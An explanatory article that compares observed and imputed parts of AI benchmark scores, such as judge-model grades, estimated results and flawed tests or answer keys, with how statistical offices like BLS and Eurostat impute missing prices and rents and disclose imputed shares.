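# Observed and Imputed Parts of AI Safety and Capability Scores

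## What counts as observed and what counts as imputed

AI developers, researchers and governments compare AI systems largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Some of the values behind a published score are direct records of a specialist's marks. Others are substitutes, such as a mark given by another AI model or a value that an analyst used a formula to fill in for a test that nobody ran. Statisticians call this substitution imputation. The offices that compile consumer price indexes have long used it because some of the prices they need are always missing.

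### Benchmark scores and price indexes

A benchmark is a set of items, each a single question or task. The model under test answers every item, a grader turns each answer into a number, and the evaluator averages the numbers. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the average is the proportion of correct answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that evaluators often report this single accuracy figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a set of very hard mathematics problems, uses this kind of scoring. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its final answer and gets one point or none.

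Many tasks have no single right answer. Graders then use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives the arithmetic in full. Let c be 1 if an answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not. The score on a question with k criteria is

s = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k

and the model's overall score is the plain average of s over 615 questions. An AI model, which evaluators call a judge when it does this work, supplies every c. The formula has no other input from the grading, so all of the score rests on the judge.

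A composite score combines several benchmarks. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing company Artificial Analysis sorts nine evaluations into four categories and gives each category 25% of the total. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and uses models that took several tests to put all the tests on one scale. The index's technical paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses whole-benchmark averages because results on single questions are often unavailable. Users therefore cannot tell from the index's inputs which of the underlying grades a person gave.

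A consumer price index measures the average change over time in the prices households pay for a basket of goods and services. According to its *Consumer Price Index* handbook, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides urban America into 32 areas and household spending into 243 basic items, which gives 7,776 cells, such as electricity in and around Philadelphia. Within a cell, the Bureau typically divides each sampled item's current price by its previous price and averages the ratios. It then combines the cells, using weights from surveys of household spending, and scales the result to equal 100 in a base period, 1982–84 for most series. For 24 categories with small weights, it uses the price movement of related categories. The AI counterpart of a cell is one model on one benchmark.

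### Definitions

Whether a value counts as observed depends on the target quantity, which is what the evaluator wants the score to measure, such as the share of answers that are in fact correct.

- An **observed component** is a part of a score whose value came from the procedure that defines the target quantity.
- An **imputed component** is a part whose value came from a model, a rule or a related measurement in place of that procedure.
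- The **imputed share** is the fraction of the score, by count or by weight, that consists of imputed components.

Price statisticians state what they are trying to measure. For the US consumer price index, the target is the cost of maintaining the standard of living of a base period, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025) points out that a stated target helps in judging changes of method and addressing bias. AI evaluators are often less explicit about their target. NIST warns that common ways of reporting results conflate different notions of performance, and it distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

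A practical check for imputation is whether somebody could have run the defining procedure on the item but did not. For example, a price collector could have visited the shop, or an expert could have read the answer. The check is harder to apply to owner-occupied housing, since homeowners pay no rent that a collector could record. The Bureau uses a sample of rented homes to estimate how the rental value of owned homes changes, and it imputes a rent to every homeowner to set the category's weight. Matsumoto and Stockburger report that this category made up 25 percent of the index in December 2022. An owner could in principle rent out the home and learn its rent, so the definition above agrees with official usage, but the value is hypothetical in a way that a missing bread price is not.

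### Hard cases

Software benchmarks often grade code by running unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real issues from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* counts an issue as solved if the tests designated for it pass after the model's patch, or code edit, is applied. Each result is an observation when the target is the share of patches that pass the tests, but a related measurement standing in for a review of the code when the target is the share of patches that are correct.

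The gap between the two can be large. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. Their acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' own strictness. Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests with this flaw. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are also broken, some with tests that are too strict and others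 with tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass.

An expert's grade is itself a judgment. METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Agreement can be much closer. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 between two human graders, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Those graders had written criteria with points attached, whereas METR's maintainers had to decide whether they would take the code. It makes sense to include the experts and their instructions in the definition of the target, such as the share of patches that current maintainers would accept. Their decisions then count as observed, with noise. An evaluator who wants to know whether the code will fail in use must treat even the maintainers' review as a substitute, but applying that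 standard generally would leave almost nothing observed.

The third difficulty arises when answers are graded by exact match to a wrong answer key. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Where the old key was wrong, a model could solve the problem and get no credit. That grade is false but still observed, because it came from the defining procedure, comparison with the mathematicians' key, rather than from a substitute. Likewise, a price is still observed if the collector copies it from the wrong loaf. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an item on the news aggregator backlist, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

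It is hard to say how common such keys are elsewhere. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checked about 1,000 questions on which at least half the models had chosen the same answer and the key marked it wrong. The key was mistaken in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%. Neither figure describes the benchmarks as a whole, because the auditors picked questions where many models disagreed with the key.

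### Where imputation enters a score

A grade is imputed when a judge model's mark replaces an expert's. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its index's grader models and one of its tests in August and reported slightly higher scores, which it attributed to more robust grading. The effect of changing graders can therefore be mistaken for a change in the models being tested.

**The test case or its label can be imputed.** If a model wrote the answer key, a score based on exact matches to that key still depends on imputed values. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, observes that developers often build benchmarks from earlier benchmarks or from synthetic pipelines, so an error at any stage carries over into later ones. Some labels affect only the breakdown of a score. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of reading long documents, one model labeled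 the task types in a single pass, and no person verified the labels. A score for "counting tasks" depends on those labels, but the total score does not. A label can also be a quantity. For 7,524 code changes in OpenAI's Codex repository, Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed, because measuring this directly would have required engineers to redo the work.

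No laboratory runs every model on every test. RankedAGI, a small leaderboard site, has actual results for about a sixth of its model-benchmark pairs. It estimates the rest and labels them as estimates. An old value can also fill a gap. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, notes that Artificial Analysis freezes one component's rating in its official total, while the separately published rating may keep changing. This is close to carry-forward, in which a statistical office repeats the last recorded price.

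Epoch AI plots real results as dots and fits a curve through them that gives the expected benchmark score at each level of its index. Readers can check the curve against data within the range of the dots, but not beyond the last one, where nothing has been tested. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of a standard that official statisticians use to exchange data, has separate codes for the two situations, with "estimated" reserved for a quantity that already exists and "forecast" for one that lies in the future.

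Evaluators sometimes adjust scores for differences in writing style, graders or test version. Price statisticians do the same when a new television replaces an old one. In a method called hedonic adjustment, they use a regression on product features to remove the part of the price difference that is due to quality. METR makes a simple correction for strict reviewers by dividing each acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. This reduces the average gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 points to 24.2. Both figures use the same maintainer decisions, so the 10.7-point difference comes from the adjustment.

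### Sampling error and poor validity

Sampling error arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible items. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is roughly √(p(1−p)/n). At 72%, that is 4.5 percentage points with 100 items and 1.4 with 1,000. Imputation error need not shrink as items are added, since a judge that is too lenient on the first hundred answers will probably be too lenient on the next nine hundred. The usual confidence interval also omits this error. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* computes its intervals by resampling the questions 500 times, keeping the judge's marks for each question unchanged. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions, but a systematic error by the judge shifts the whole interval.

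Poor validity is a mismatch between the target quantity and the ability that people care about. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to define a concept before justifying the test as a measure of it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the validity of 56 benchmarks. Many of them, such as the medical examination questions in MedQA, use exact matching and need no judge. A MedQA score can therefore have an imputed share of zero and still be a poor guide to how a model would handle patients.

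The two problems are linked in practice. The Network's guidance warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, which changes the target. To check the grading, the guidance recommends comparing automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample. This comparison can reveal a bad judge but cannot fix a badly chosen target.

### Two scores of 72%

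Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions, and that the target quantity is the share of answers an expert would mark correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an expert graded | 100 | 20 |
| Correct according to the expert | 72 | 15 |
| Answers a judge graded | 0 | 80 |
| Correct according to the judge | 0 | 57 |
| Score | 72% | 72% |
| Imputed share | 0% | 80% |

The standard formula gives both scores the same sampling error, 4.5 points. But if the judge was wrong on one answer in ten, eight of Model B's grades are wrong, and an expert who graded every answer would have given it a score between 64% and 80%. Without any information about the judge, the 20 expert grades establish only that that score lies between 15% and 95%. A leaderboard that lists both models at 72% doesn't show this difference, and the SDMX convention also lets readers assume that a value without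 a flag is normal.

A score with a high imputed share can still have a small error. For its main analysis, METR sent maintainers only the patches that had passed the tests and recorded the rest as failures. Its counts imply that 65 of 95 issues (68%) have an imputed failure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32 (34%) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rule is plausible, and METR checked it by having maintainers read 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. But 27 issues is a small sample, so a 95% interval around that rate reaches about 19%, and OpenAI's finding on overly strict tests is a reason to take the upper part of that range seriously. Any error in the rule makes the maintainers' acceptance rate look too low. If the tests wrongly reject the same fraction of each model's failures, the rate is understated about twice as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as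 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about twice as many imputed failures.

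## How price statisticians fill in missing prices

A price index needs each item's price in two successive periods. If a collector finds a shop closed in October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has no October price to compare with September's or November's. It fills the gap from a fixed list of sources, using each one only when those before it have no data.

### The order of sources

BLS first looks at other prices for the same item in the same area, a method BLS's *Imputation* calls home-cell imputation. If the bread prices collected in Philadelphia rose by 3% on average, BLS assumes that a loaf collectors could not price also rose by 3%.

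When the cell has no usable prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses prices from a different cell. *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025), a chart by the investment firm Apollo based on BLS data, includes a note that defines different-cell imputation as using the same item in other areas or related items in the same area. According to its handbook, BLS uses carry-forward only when no other method is possible or when prices are fixed, for instance by regulation.

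The order follows from the index's purpose, which is to measure the prices people paid in the current month. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the agency therefore prefers price movements observed in that month to past trends or forecasts. For example, if a loaf's October price is missing, the October price of a loaf in another city provides information about that month that the first loaf's September price does not.

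### An example with four loaves

Suppose that a cell contains four loaves with equal weights, and that collectors price only three of them in October. Loaf A has gone from $4.00 to $4.20, loaf B from $5.00 to $5.10 and loaf C from $3.00 to $3.06. Loaf D cost $2.00 in September. For most items BLS takes the geometric mean of the price ratios, so the change for the cell is

R = (1.05 × 1.02 × 1.02 × d)^(1/4)

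where d is the ratio that BLS supplies for loaf D. Home-cell imputation sets d to the geometric mean of the other three ratios, about 1.03. If bread in nearby smaller cities rose by 1%, different-cell imputation sets d to 1.01. Carry-forward sets it to 1. In November the collectors find loaf D at $2.08 and the other prices unchanged.

| Method | October price given to loaf D | October change | November change | Change over both months |
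|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home cell | $2.06 | 2.99% | 0.24% | 3.24% |
| Different cell | $2.02 | 2.49% | 0.73% | 3.24% |
| Carry-forward | $2.00 | 2.23% | 0.99% | 3.24% |

BLS would use the home cell here because it has three prices to impute from. If all four prices were missing, the October change would be 1%, taken from the nearby cities, or zero if nobody had collected prices there either.

The choice of method changes October's figure by about three quarters of a percentage point, although only one price in four is missing. If someone prices loaf D again in November, the choice no longer affects the total, because the imputed price is the numerator of October's ratio and the denominator of November's, so it cancels out. If the loaf leaves the sample before then, the index keeps October's error.

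### When the assumptions fail

Home-cell imputation assumes that the missing price moved like the collected ones. This is reasonable if prices go missing at random, the case in which *Imputation and Price Indexes* (Feenstra and Diewert) compares carry-forward with cell averages. It is not reasonable if the reason a price is missing also affects the price. For example, car prices often rise when a new model year replaces the old one, and an average over all cars on sale would miss that rise. For many such replacements, BLS uses class-mean imputation, which uses only the price changes of items in the cell that are being replaced at the same time.

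Different-cell imputation assumes that prices in neighbouring markets, or prices of related products, move together. A local tax or a price war between two supermarkets is enough to make this false. Carry-forward assumes that the missing price has not changed, so BLS warns that it may understate inflation when prices are generally rising and overstate it when they are falling. When most prices are not changing, it gives the right price for most of the missing items.

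The rent survey is a hard test of the home-cell idea because so much of its data is missing. BLS follows about 40,000 rented homes and uses them to estimate both tenants' rent and owners' equivalent rent, the rental value of owned homes. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026) report in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter* that BLS now imputes roughly 40% of the observations. Some of those homes are vacant, but in most cases the collectors could not reach anyone or the respondent refused.

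To fill in a rent, BLS sorts the homes in each city into thirds by their rent six months earlier. It then applies the average change among the homes with data in the same third:

imputed rent = rent six months ago × (weighted sum of current rents ÷ weighted sum of the same homes' earlier rents)

If a third has too few respondents, BLS merges it with another. Some of the inputs are also imputed. BLS fills in rents for vacant homes first and treats those values as data, and the rent from six months ago may be imputed too. About 40% of imputations for non-response occur in runs of two or more missed surveys.

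Response rates differ by only a few percentage points between the rent-level thirds, so sorting homes by rent level does little to correct for non-response. Building type matters much more. About half of single-family homes have recently not responded, roughly double the rate for apartments. Long-standing tenants also seem to respond less often than new ones, but this is less certain because BLS cannot see whether an unresponsive home has changed tenants and carries forward the last known move-in date. These differences in response can bias the index only if rent growth also differs between the groups, and it does. Rents have risen faster in apartments than in detached houses, and faster for new tenants than for continuing ones.

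Even so, changing the method changed the index very little. Loewenstein and colleagues recomputed rent inflation with homes grouped by building type, and again with homes grouped only by city and month. Both results were almost identical to the current method's. Grouping by recorded length of tenancy lowered annual rent inflation by about 0.05 percentage points in most periods and by 0.2 points in 2020 and 2021. Their preferred version uses Census Bureau survey data to estimate how many unresponsive homes have new tenants, and its annual rate is at most 0.25 points below the current method's. Regressions that combined several characteristics also gave similar indexes. The differences were larger under extreme assumptions, such as a new tenant every year in each unresponsive home.

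Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that the current method is not causing substantial bias, because such bias would have made the methods diverge. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests, because every method uses data from homes that responded. If unresponsive homes differ from responding homes of the same type and tenancy, all the methods will be wrong in the same direction and will still agree.

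The accuracy checks are not very reassuring either. When the researchers hid rents they knew and imputed them, the average error was 0.20% under the current method and 0.18% under their preferred one. The economist Boaz Abramson calls this difference minor in *Discussion of "Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI"* and suggests machine learning, although Loewenstein and colleagues worry that the sample is too small for it. Homes that stopped responding and later started again provide a more direct test. Their imputed rents were on average 1.17% too high by the time BLS collected an actual rent, after gaps of varying length.

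### October 2025

From 1 October to 12 November 2025, a lapse in federal funding stopped most work on the index. BLS had finished collecting September's prices, but it collected no survey prices for October. That left no prices in any cell from which to estimate the missing ones, so BLS carried forward an earlier price for every surveyed item. For goods and services, it repeated September's prices, or August's in cities that it surveys every other month.

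BLS filled in October's missing rents with rents from April. It divides its rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, and October's panel had last reported in April. To get a monthly figure, BLS takes the sixth root of the ratio of a panel's current rents to its rents six months earlier. Using April's rents for October made this ratio 1, so its sixth root was also 1. The rent index therefore stayed at its September value of 438.212, and the index for owners' equivalent rent stayed at 431.246.

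BLS did not publish October values for most series, and its tables show a dash, but it built November's index on the unchanged values. Prices of goods and services mostly caught up in November, as loaf D's does in the example, because collectors returned to the same items. Rents could not catch up this way because November's panel consists of different homes, whose rents BLS compared with their own rents from May, so the missing October change stayed missing.

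Some readers had to work out the zero for themselves. Omair Sharif, an inflation analyst quoted in the newsletter econjared, did so from the two-month averages for housing. Haver Analytics' *A Dodgy CPI Rent Reading for November* (2026) notes that later clarifications from BLS confirmed such suspicions. The economist Diane Swonk said in Fortune (2025) that the housing figure looked too low, even allowing for the cooling she had expected. CEPR, a Washington think tank, also thought the figures understated inflation but attributed this to a lack of data, not manipulation.

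### Why BLS kept its rule

BLS considered collecting October's prices retroactively but decided against it. Its surveys do not rely on people's memory of past prices, and it did not have the staff to collect two months of data in two weeks.

BLS also decided not to use a better estimate for rents. According to BLS, an unvetted, last-minute method could have looked like unscientific manipulation of the data. A change of that size would normally require a notice in the Federal Register and a public comment period. The agency had also built and tested its software for the existing rules, and rewriting it would have delayed November's index and those that followed. BLS kept the existing rules and published November's figures within ten days of the original date.

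The November 2020 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handbook lists only cell-relative imputation (the home-cell method) and class-mean imputation, while the January 2025 edition adds carry-forward. Because the rule was in place before October 2025, BLS could not have chosen it for its effect on that month's inflation, which counts against the charge of manipulation. That does not make zero a good estimate of October's price change. In BLS's *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI*, Bowman and Brown (2026) describe an unchanged October as "an unlikely economic reality" and say that BLS may consider a better method for large interruptions. There were good reasons not to improvise a method in November 2025, but they don't apply to adopting a better last resort in advance.

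The Cleveland Fed filled the same gap with estimates from its own inflation model. For seasonal adjustment, which needed an unbroken series, BLS itself used another method, the geometric mean of the September and November index values.

### What other methods would have given

Bowman and Brown recalculated both housing indexes with four alternative methods, one of them in two versions. In the table, "understatement" means how many percentage points lower the published 12-month rate for owners' equivalent rent was than the rate from the alternative method.

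| Method | What it uses for October | Rent index, October 2025 | Understatement, owners' equivalent rent | Rent index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward (actual) | April's rents | 438.212 | – | 445.029 |
| Backcast | November's index change | 439.275 | 0.35 | 445.101 |
| Interpolation | Average of September's and November's index changes | 439.361 | 0.28 | 445.063 |
| Forecast | The same panel's average change since April 2021 | 440.133 | 0.43 | 445.021 |
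| Categorical average | A rise, fall or no change drawn from each home's history | 440.353 | 0.48 | 445.050 |
| Categorical average with aging adjustment | The same, with an allowance for wear on the building | 440.536 | 0.61 | 445.051 |

The alternatives differ mainly because they use data from different periods. Backcasting and interpolation use the autumn of 2025, when rents were rising slowly, while the other methods use a history that includes much faster increases. For tenants' rent, the understatement ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 points.

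The understatement of 0.28 to 0.61 points persisted from October to March. Owner-occupied housing makes up about a quarter of the overall index, so this error alone would have lowered overall 12-month inflation by roughly 0.07 to 0.15 points. The published rate for November was 2.7%. Monthly changes in the two housing indexes from November to March were unaffected, because each index was too low by the same proportion at the start and end of the month.

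In April 2026 BLS surveyed the April/October panel again, and the published and alternative indexes converged. All six versions of the rent index were between 445.021 and 445.101, and all six versions of the owners' equivalent rent index were between 439.082 and 439.115. Bowman and Brown attribute the small remaining differences to changes in the sample, the weights and the aging adjustment.

### Why a later survey could correct the error

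The indexes converged because October's rent appears twice in the calculation. If r is the panel's average rent, then ignoring the aging adjustment,

(r_Oct25 / r_Apr25)^(1/6) × (r_Apr26 / r_Oct25)^(1/6) = (r_Apr26 / r_Apr25)^(1/6)

The value BLS gives October 2025's rent cancels out of the total change from April 2025 to April 2026. BLS had set it equal to the April 2025 rent, so the whole year's increase was recorded in April 2026. The rent index rose by 0.49% that month, after monthly rises of 0.10% to 0.32% since November.

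April's figures also help in judging the alternatives, because they determine the total change for October and April combined, which was about 0.47% for owners' equivalent rent. The categorical average with the aging adjustment had assigned 0.59% to October alone, so its index had to fall in April. An even split would imply an understatement of about 0.24 points, slightly below the alternatives' range of 0.28–0.61. Rents may not have risen evenly over the year, but the top of that range looks too high.

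BLS did not apply the correction to months it had already published, so the housing indexes for November 2025 to March 2026 remain too low. These indexes are the starting points for 12-month rates a year later. Unless BLS revises them, housing inflation will look too high from November 2026 to March 2027, by about as much as it looked too low before. The 12-month rate for October 2026 had no starting point, and Cameron (2026) reports in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that BLS published no annual rate for that month.

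It also worked only because BLS went back to the same homes. Since 2012 a home has stayed in the survey for six years, so about a sixth of the sample leaves each year. Among homes that leave, the share that did not respond to their last survey has grown from 15% to 40%. BLS will not collect a later rent from these nonresponding homes to cancel the errors in their imputed rents. Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with a simple model of a rental market where rents grow by 5% a year. Giving every unresponsive home the average change among responding homes made the index grow 0.78 points too slowly. Grouping homes by building type left it only 0.04 points too high, although that method made larger average errors on individual homes. The index's accuracy depends most on how well a method estimates rents in the homes that leave without responding.

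AI scores can lack this kind of correction. A judge model's mistake stays in the score until somebody regrades the answer. An estimated benchmark result is easier to correct, because an evaluator can run the test later and replace the estimate. If the developer has withdrawn the model by then, the estimate is permanent, like the last imputed rent of a home that has left the survey.

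## How statistical offices count and publish what they imputed

Statistical offices publish how much they imputed, but one month's data can give several shares, partly because the share can be measured by weight or by number of prices. *Measuring inflation in the EU in times of COVID-19* (Lamboray, Evangelista and Konijn) gives the example of a component with 10% of a category's weight but 20% of its prices. If the office imputes that component, the category's imputed share is 10% by weight and 20% by number of prices.

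The numerator of an imputed share also depends on what the office counts as imputed. When shops closed in 2020, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, advised national offices to look for prices on websites or by telephone. It did not count these prices as imputed if the source was reliable enough. In April 2020, BLS collectors visited no shops and took 82% of their prices from websites, all of which BLS treated as collected. Prices rose by an average of 3.2% for food items that moved from shop visits to websites that month, compared with 1.2% for food that BLS had already been pricing online. The switch may explain only part of this gap, because the two groups contained different products. An imputed share would not reflect any effect of the switch, because the website prices counted as collected.

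### Adequacy and density

BLS decides whether it has enough data to publish an index by calculating the index's adequacy. A cell, such as bread in Philadelphia, scores 1 if collectors obtained at least one price and 0 if they obtained none. Adequacy is the average of these scores, weighted by spending. For research, BLS has also calculated density, which replaces the 1 or 0 with the fraction of planned prices that collectors obtained:

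adequacy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

density = w₁(c₁/p₁) + w₂(c₂/p₂) + … + wₙ(cₙ/pₙ)

In this formula, w is a cell's share of spending, a is its score of 1 or 0, c is the number of prices collected and p is the number planned. If BLS planned 100 prices in a cell and collected one, the cell's adequacy is 1 and its density is 0.01. Collecting the other 99 would raise the density to 1 and leave the adequacy unchanged. A composite AI score would likewise have perfect adequacy if an expert graded only one answer on each benchmark.

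Adequacy for the all-items index stayed near 94% in the spring of 2020, while the pandemic reduced density from about 70% to 57.5%.

| Percent | January 2020 | May 2020 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items, adequacy | 94.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| All items, density | 69.6 | 57.5 | 63.7 |
| Ham, adequacy | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Ham, density | 79.6 | 44.6 | 75.4 |
| Leased vehicles, adequacy | 70.4 | 50.2 | 62.3 |
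| Leased vehicles, density | 27.9 | 8.4 | 16.2 |

The two measures give similar results for most items, and their correlation across item categories was 0.87 from January 2020 to July 2023. Ham is an exception. In May 2020 collectors were obtaining less than half of the planned ham prices, but adequacy barely changed because nearly every area still had at least one price.

A density of 70% does not mean that BLS imputed the other 30%. According to BLS's *Response Rates for the Consumer Price Indexes*, the agency doubles most of its clothing sample and prices each half for only part of the year, so many eligible items are out of season at any time. This probably helps explain why clothing had a density of only 54% even in January 2020. Density also doesn't reflect sample size. A cell with one price collected out of one planned has a density of 1, while a cell with 40 collected out of 100 has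 a density of 0.4. If individual price changes have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 5 points in the first cell and 0.8 in the second.

The response rates come in two versions. One is the share of the sample for which collectors obtained data, and the other is the share BLS used in its estimates, including imputed prices. For rent, the second rate is always 100% because every eligible home has either a collected or an imputed rent.

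BLS can also count empty cells, which have no prices. Of the 7,776 cells, 186 (2.4%) were empty in January 2020 and 393 (5.1%) in November 2022. The gaps were concentrated in services whose providers are hard to recruit. Over the whole period to July 2023, 53% of the cells for repairing household items and 39% of those for gardening and lawn care were empty. BLS tested the effect by filling empty cells with the national average for the same item instead of a nearby area's price change. This raised the all-items index for July 2023 from 118.96 to 119.04, with December 2019 set to 100. Some item indexes changed much more. The index for food at workplaces and schools changed by around 1.4 percentage points a year.

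### The monthly imputation tables

BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) divides each month's imputed prices by method. In October 2026, 62% came from the home cell, 38% came from a different cell and none were carried forward. These figures add up to 100% because the table covers only imputed prices. The share of all prices that came from a different cell is

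0.38 × (imputed prices ÷ all prices)

The result is 3.8% if BLS imputed 10% of all prices and 9.5% if it imputed 25%. The table does not include the total share imputed, which this calculation requires. Boyle (2025) notes in *The Case Of The Missing Prices* that BLS does not disclose how many prices it imputed or which ones. He assumed that the total was above 15%, because BLS had recently stopped collecting about that much of its sample.

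Without the total number of imputed prices, a reader cannot tell whether imputation is becoming more common. Suppose BLS imputes 100 prices one month, 9 of them from different cells, and 50 the next month, 18 of them from different cells. The different-cell share rises from 9% to 36%, even though the number of imputed prices halves.

BLS's companion table for rents, *Imputation source for the housing survey, percent* (2026), also leaves out the share of all rents that BLS imputed. It attributes 91% of October 2026's imputed rents to homes where BLS got no interview and 9% to vacant homes. Combined with the total of roughly 40% from Loewenstein and colleagues, these shares mean that BLS imputed about 36% of all rent observations for lack of an interview and about 4% because of vacancy.

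### From 9% to 40%

Different-cell imputation supplied 9% of imputed prices in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). RTÉ's *US consumer prices increase moderately in July, as data quality concerns rising* gives 30% for May and 35% for June. The share was 32% in July and 36% in August, at the time the highest in data going back to 2019. BLS reports 34% for November 2025, 40% for December, and 37% to 40% for every month from January to October 2026.

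The timing suggests that cuts in price collection are the cause. BLS's *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) reports that, to match its workload to its resources, BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April 2025 and in Buffalo, New York, in June. BLS also suspended an average of about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas. Such cuts can leave a cell with no prices, so BLS has to use prices from another cell.

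BLS estimated the effect of losing the three cities by removing their data from past indexes. From January 2019 to May 2025, the recalculated 12-month inflation rate differed from the published one by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. Rounded to one decimal place, it was the same in 52 of the 77 months, higher by 0.1 in 14 and lower by 0.1 in 11. Because the rounded rate changed in a third of the months, the typical gap was probably about 0.03 points, which is still small but larger than the average difference because increases and decreases largely offset each other. The test did not cover the 15% cut in the other areas. BLS also did not measure the effect on indexes for individual items or places, where smaller samples make errors more likely to matter.

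### How readers misread the table

Bloomberg Law correctly described the 36% as a share of imputed prices, but others did not specify this. Apollo's June 2025 chart presents the figure as a share "in the CPI", and RTÉ used similar wording. Mori (2025), in *Why Smart Investors No Longer Trust US CPI*, reproduced Apollo's title and wrote that more than a third of the August index relied on estimated prices. The Deep Dive's *US Government Cuts Force A Third of CPI Data to Be Based* contains the same error.

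This reading treats a share of the imputed prices as a share of all prices. It also overlooks home-cell imputation, which supplied most of the other imputed prices. The 36% is therefore neither the share of the index that was estimated nor an upper limit on it. The true share could have been close to a third, because density implies that collectors missed about 36% of planned prices by weight in July 2023, before the cuts. But some of those prices may have needed no imputation, and the monthly table doesn't give the true share. BLS could prevent the confusion by adding a column for the total.

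### Publishing rules in the United States and Europe

BLS publishes an index only if its adequacy is above 0.5. *Count of CPI series inadequate for publication* (BLS, 2026) lists the number of series in the main index, which covers all urban consumers, that failed this test: 17 in September 2025, 45 in November 2025, just after the shutdown, and 12 in September 2026. The series BLS could not publish for November 2025 included motor vehicle insurance, which accounts for about 2.5% of the index.

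The rule can give odd results near the threshold. The index for leased vehicles passed in May 2020, with an adequacy of 50.2% and a density of 8.4%. In July, BLS collected a larger share of the planned prices, and density rose to 10.1%. The index still failed, because those prices came from cells with less combined weight and adequacy fell to 47.3%.

Eurostat and the UK's Office for National Statistics publish heavily imputed indexes and flag them. The UK office flags an index when more than half of its weight is imputed. During the pandemic, Eurostat asked national offices to mark a sub-index with a "U", for low reliability, if imputations exceeded 50% by weight or by number of prices. A sub-index covers one product category in one country, such as women's hairdressing in Italy. Lamboray and colleagues report the following counts for the euro area in 2020.

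| Month | Flagged sub-indices | Share of all sub-indices |
|---|---|---|
| March | 49 | 0.9% |
| April | 942 | 16.8% |
| May | 430 | 7.7% |
| June | 165 | 2.9% |
| July | 37 | 0.7% |
| August | 31 | 0.6% |
| September | 24 | 0.4% |

In April, offices flagged 62.3% of sub-indices for restaurants and hotels but only 3.6% of those for food and non-alcoholic drinks. More than 30% of the euro-area index by weight was imputed that month, almost twice the share of sub-indices with a flag. Counting flags understates how much of the index was imputed because a small category counts as much as a large one, and a sub-index that is 45% imputed gets no flag.

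Combining flags loses more information. Eurostat flagged a European aggregate if flagged sub-indices made up more than half of its weight. If 51% of the weight is in sub-indices that are each 51% imputed and the rest has no imputations, the aggregate is flagged even though only 26% of its weight is imputed. If every sub-index is 49% imputed, the aggregate is not flagged, even though 49% of its weight is imputed.

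In Eurostat's metadata files, national offices reported their imputation methods and the imputed share of each flagged sub-index and of the overall index. Konijn (2021), in *Covid-19 and the Harmonized Index of Consumer Prices*, describes monthly files with shares and methods for each product category. The offices gave a method for all but 18 of the 1,678 flags from March to September 2020. They used carry-forward 582 times, prices of the same product 472 times and a seasonal pattern 304 times.

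Lamboray and colleagues used this information to recalculate inflation without the flagged sub-indices. The resulting annual rates were lower than the published rates of 0.3% in April and 0.1% in May. Carrying forward every flagged sub-index gave even lower rates. Neither version is the true rate, because dropping a category amounts to assuming that its prices moved like the rest of the basket. But the comparison shows roughly how much the result depends on the method.

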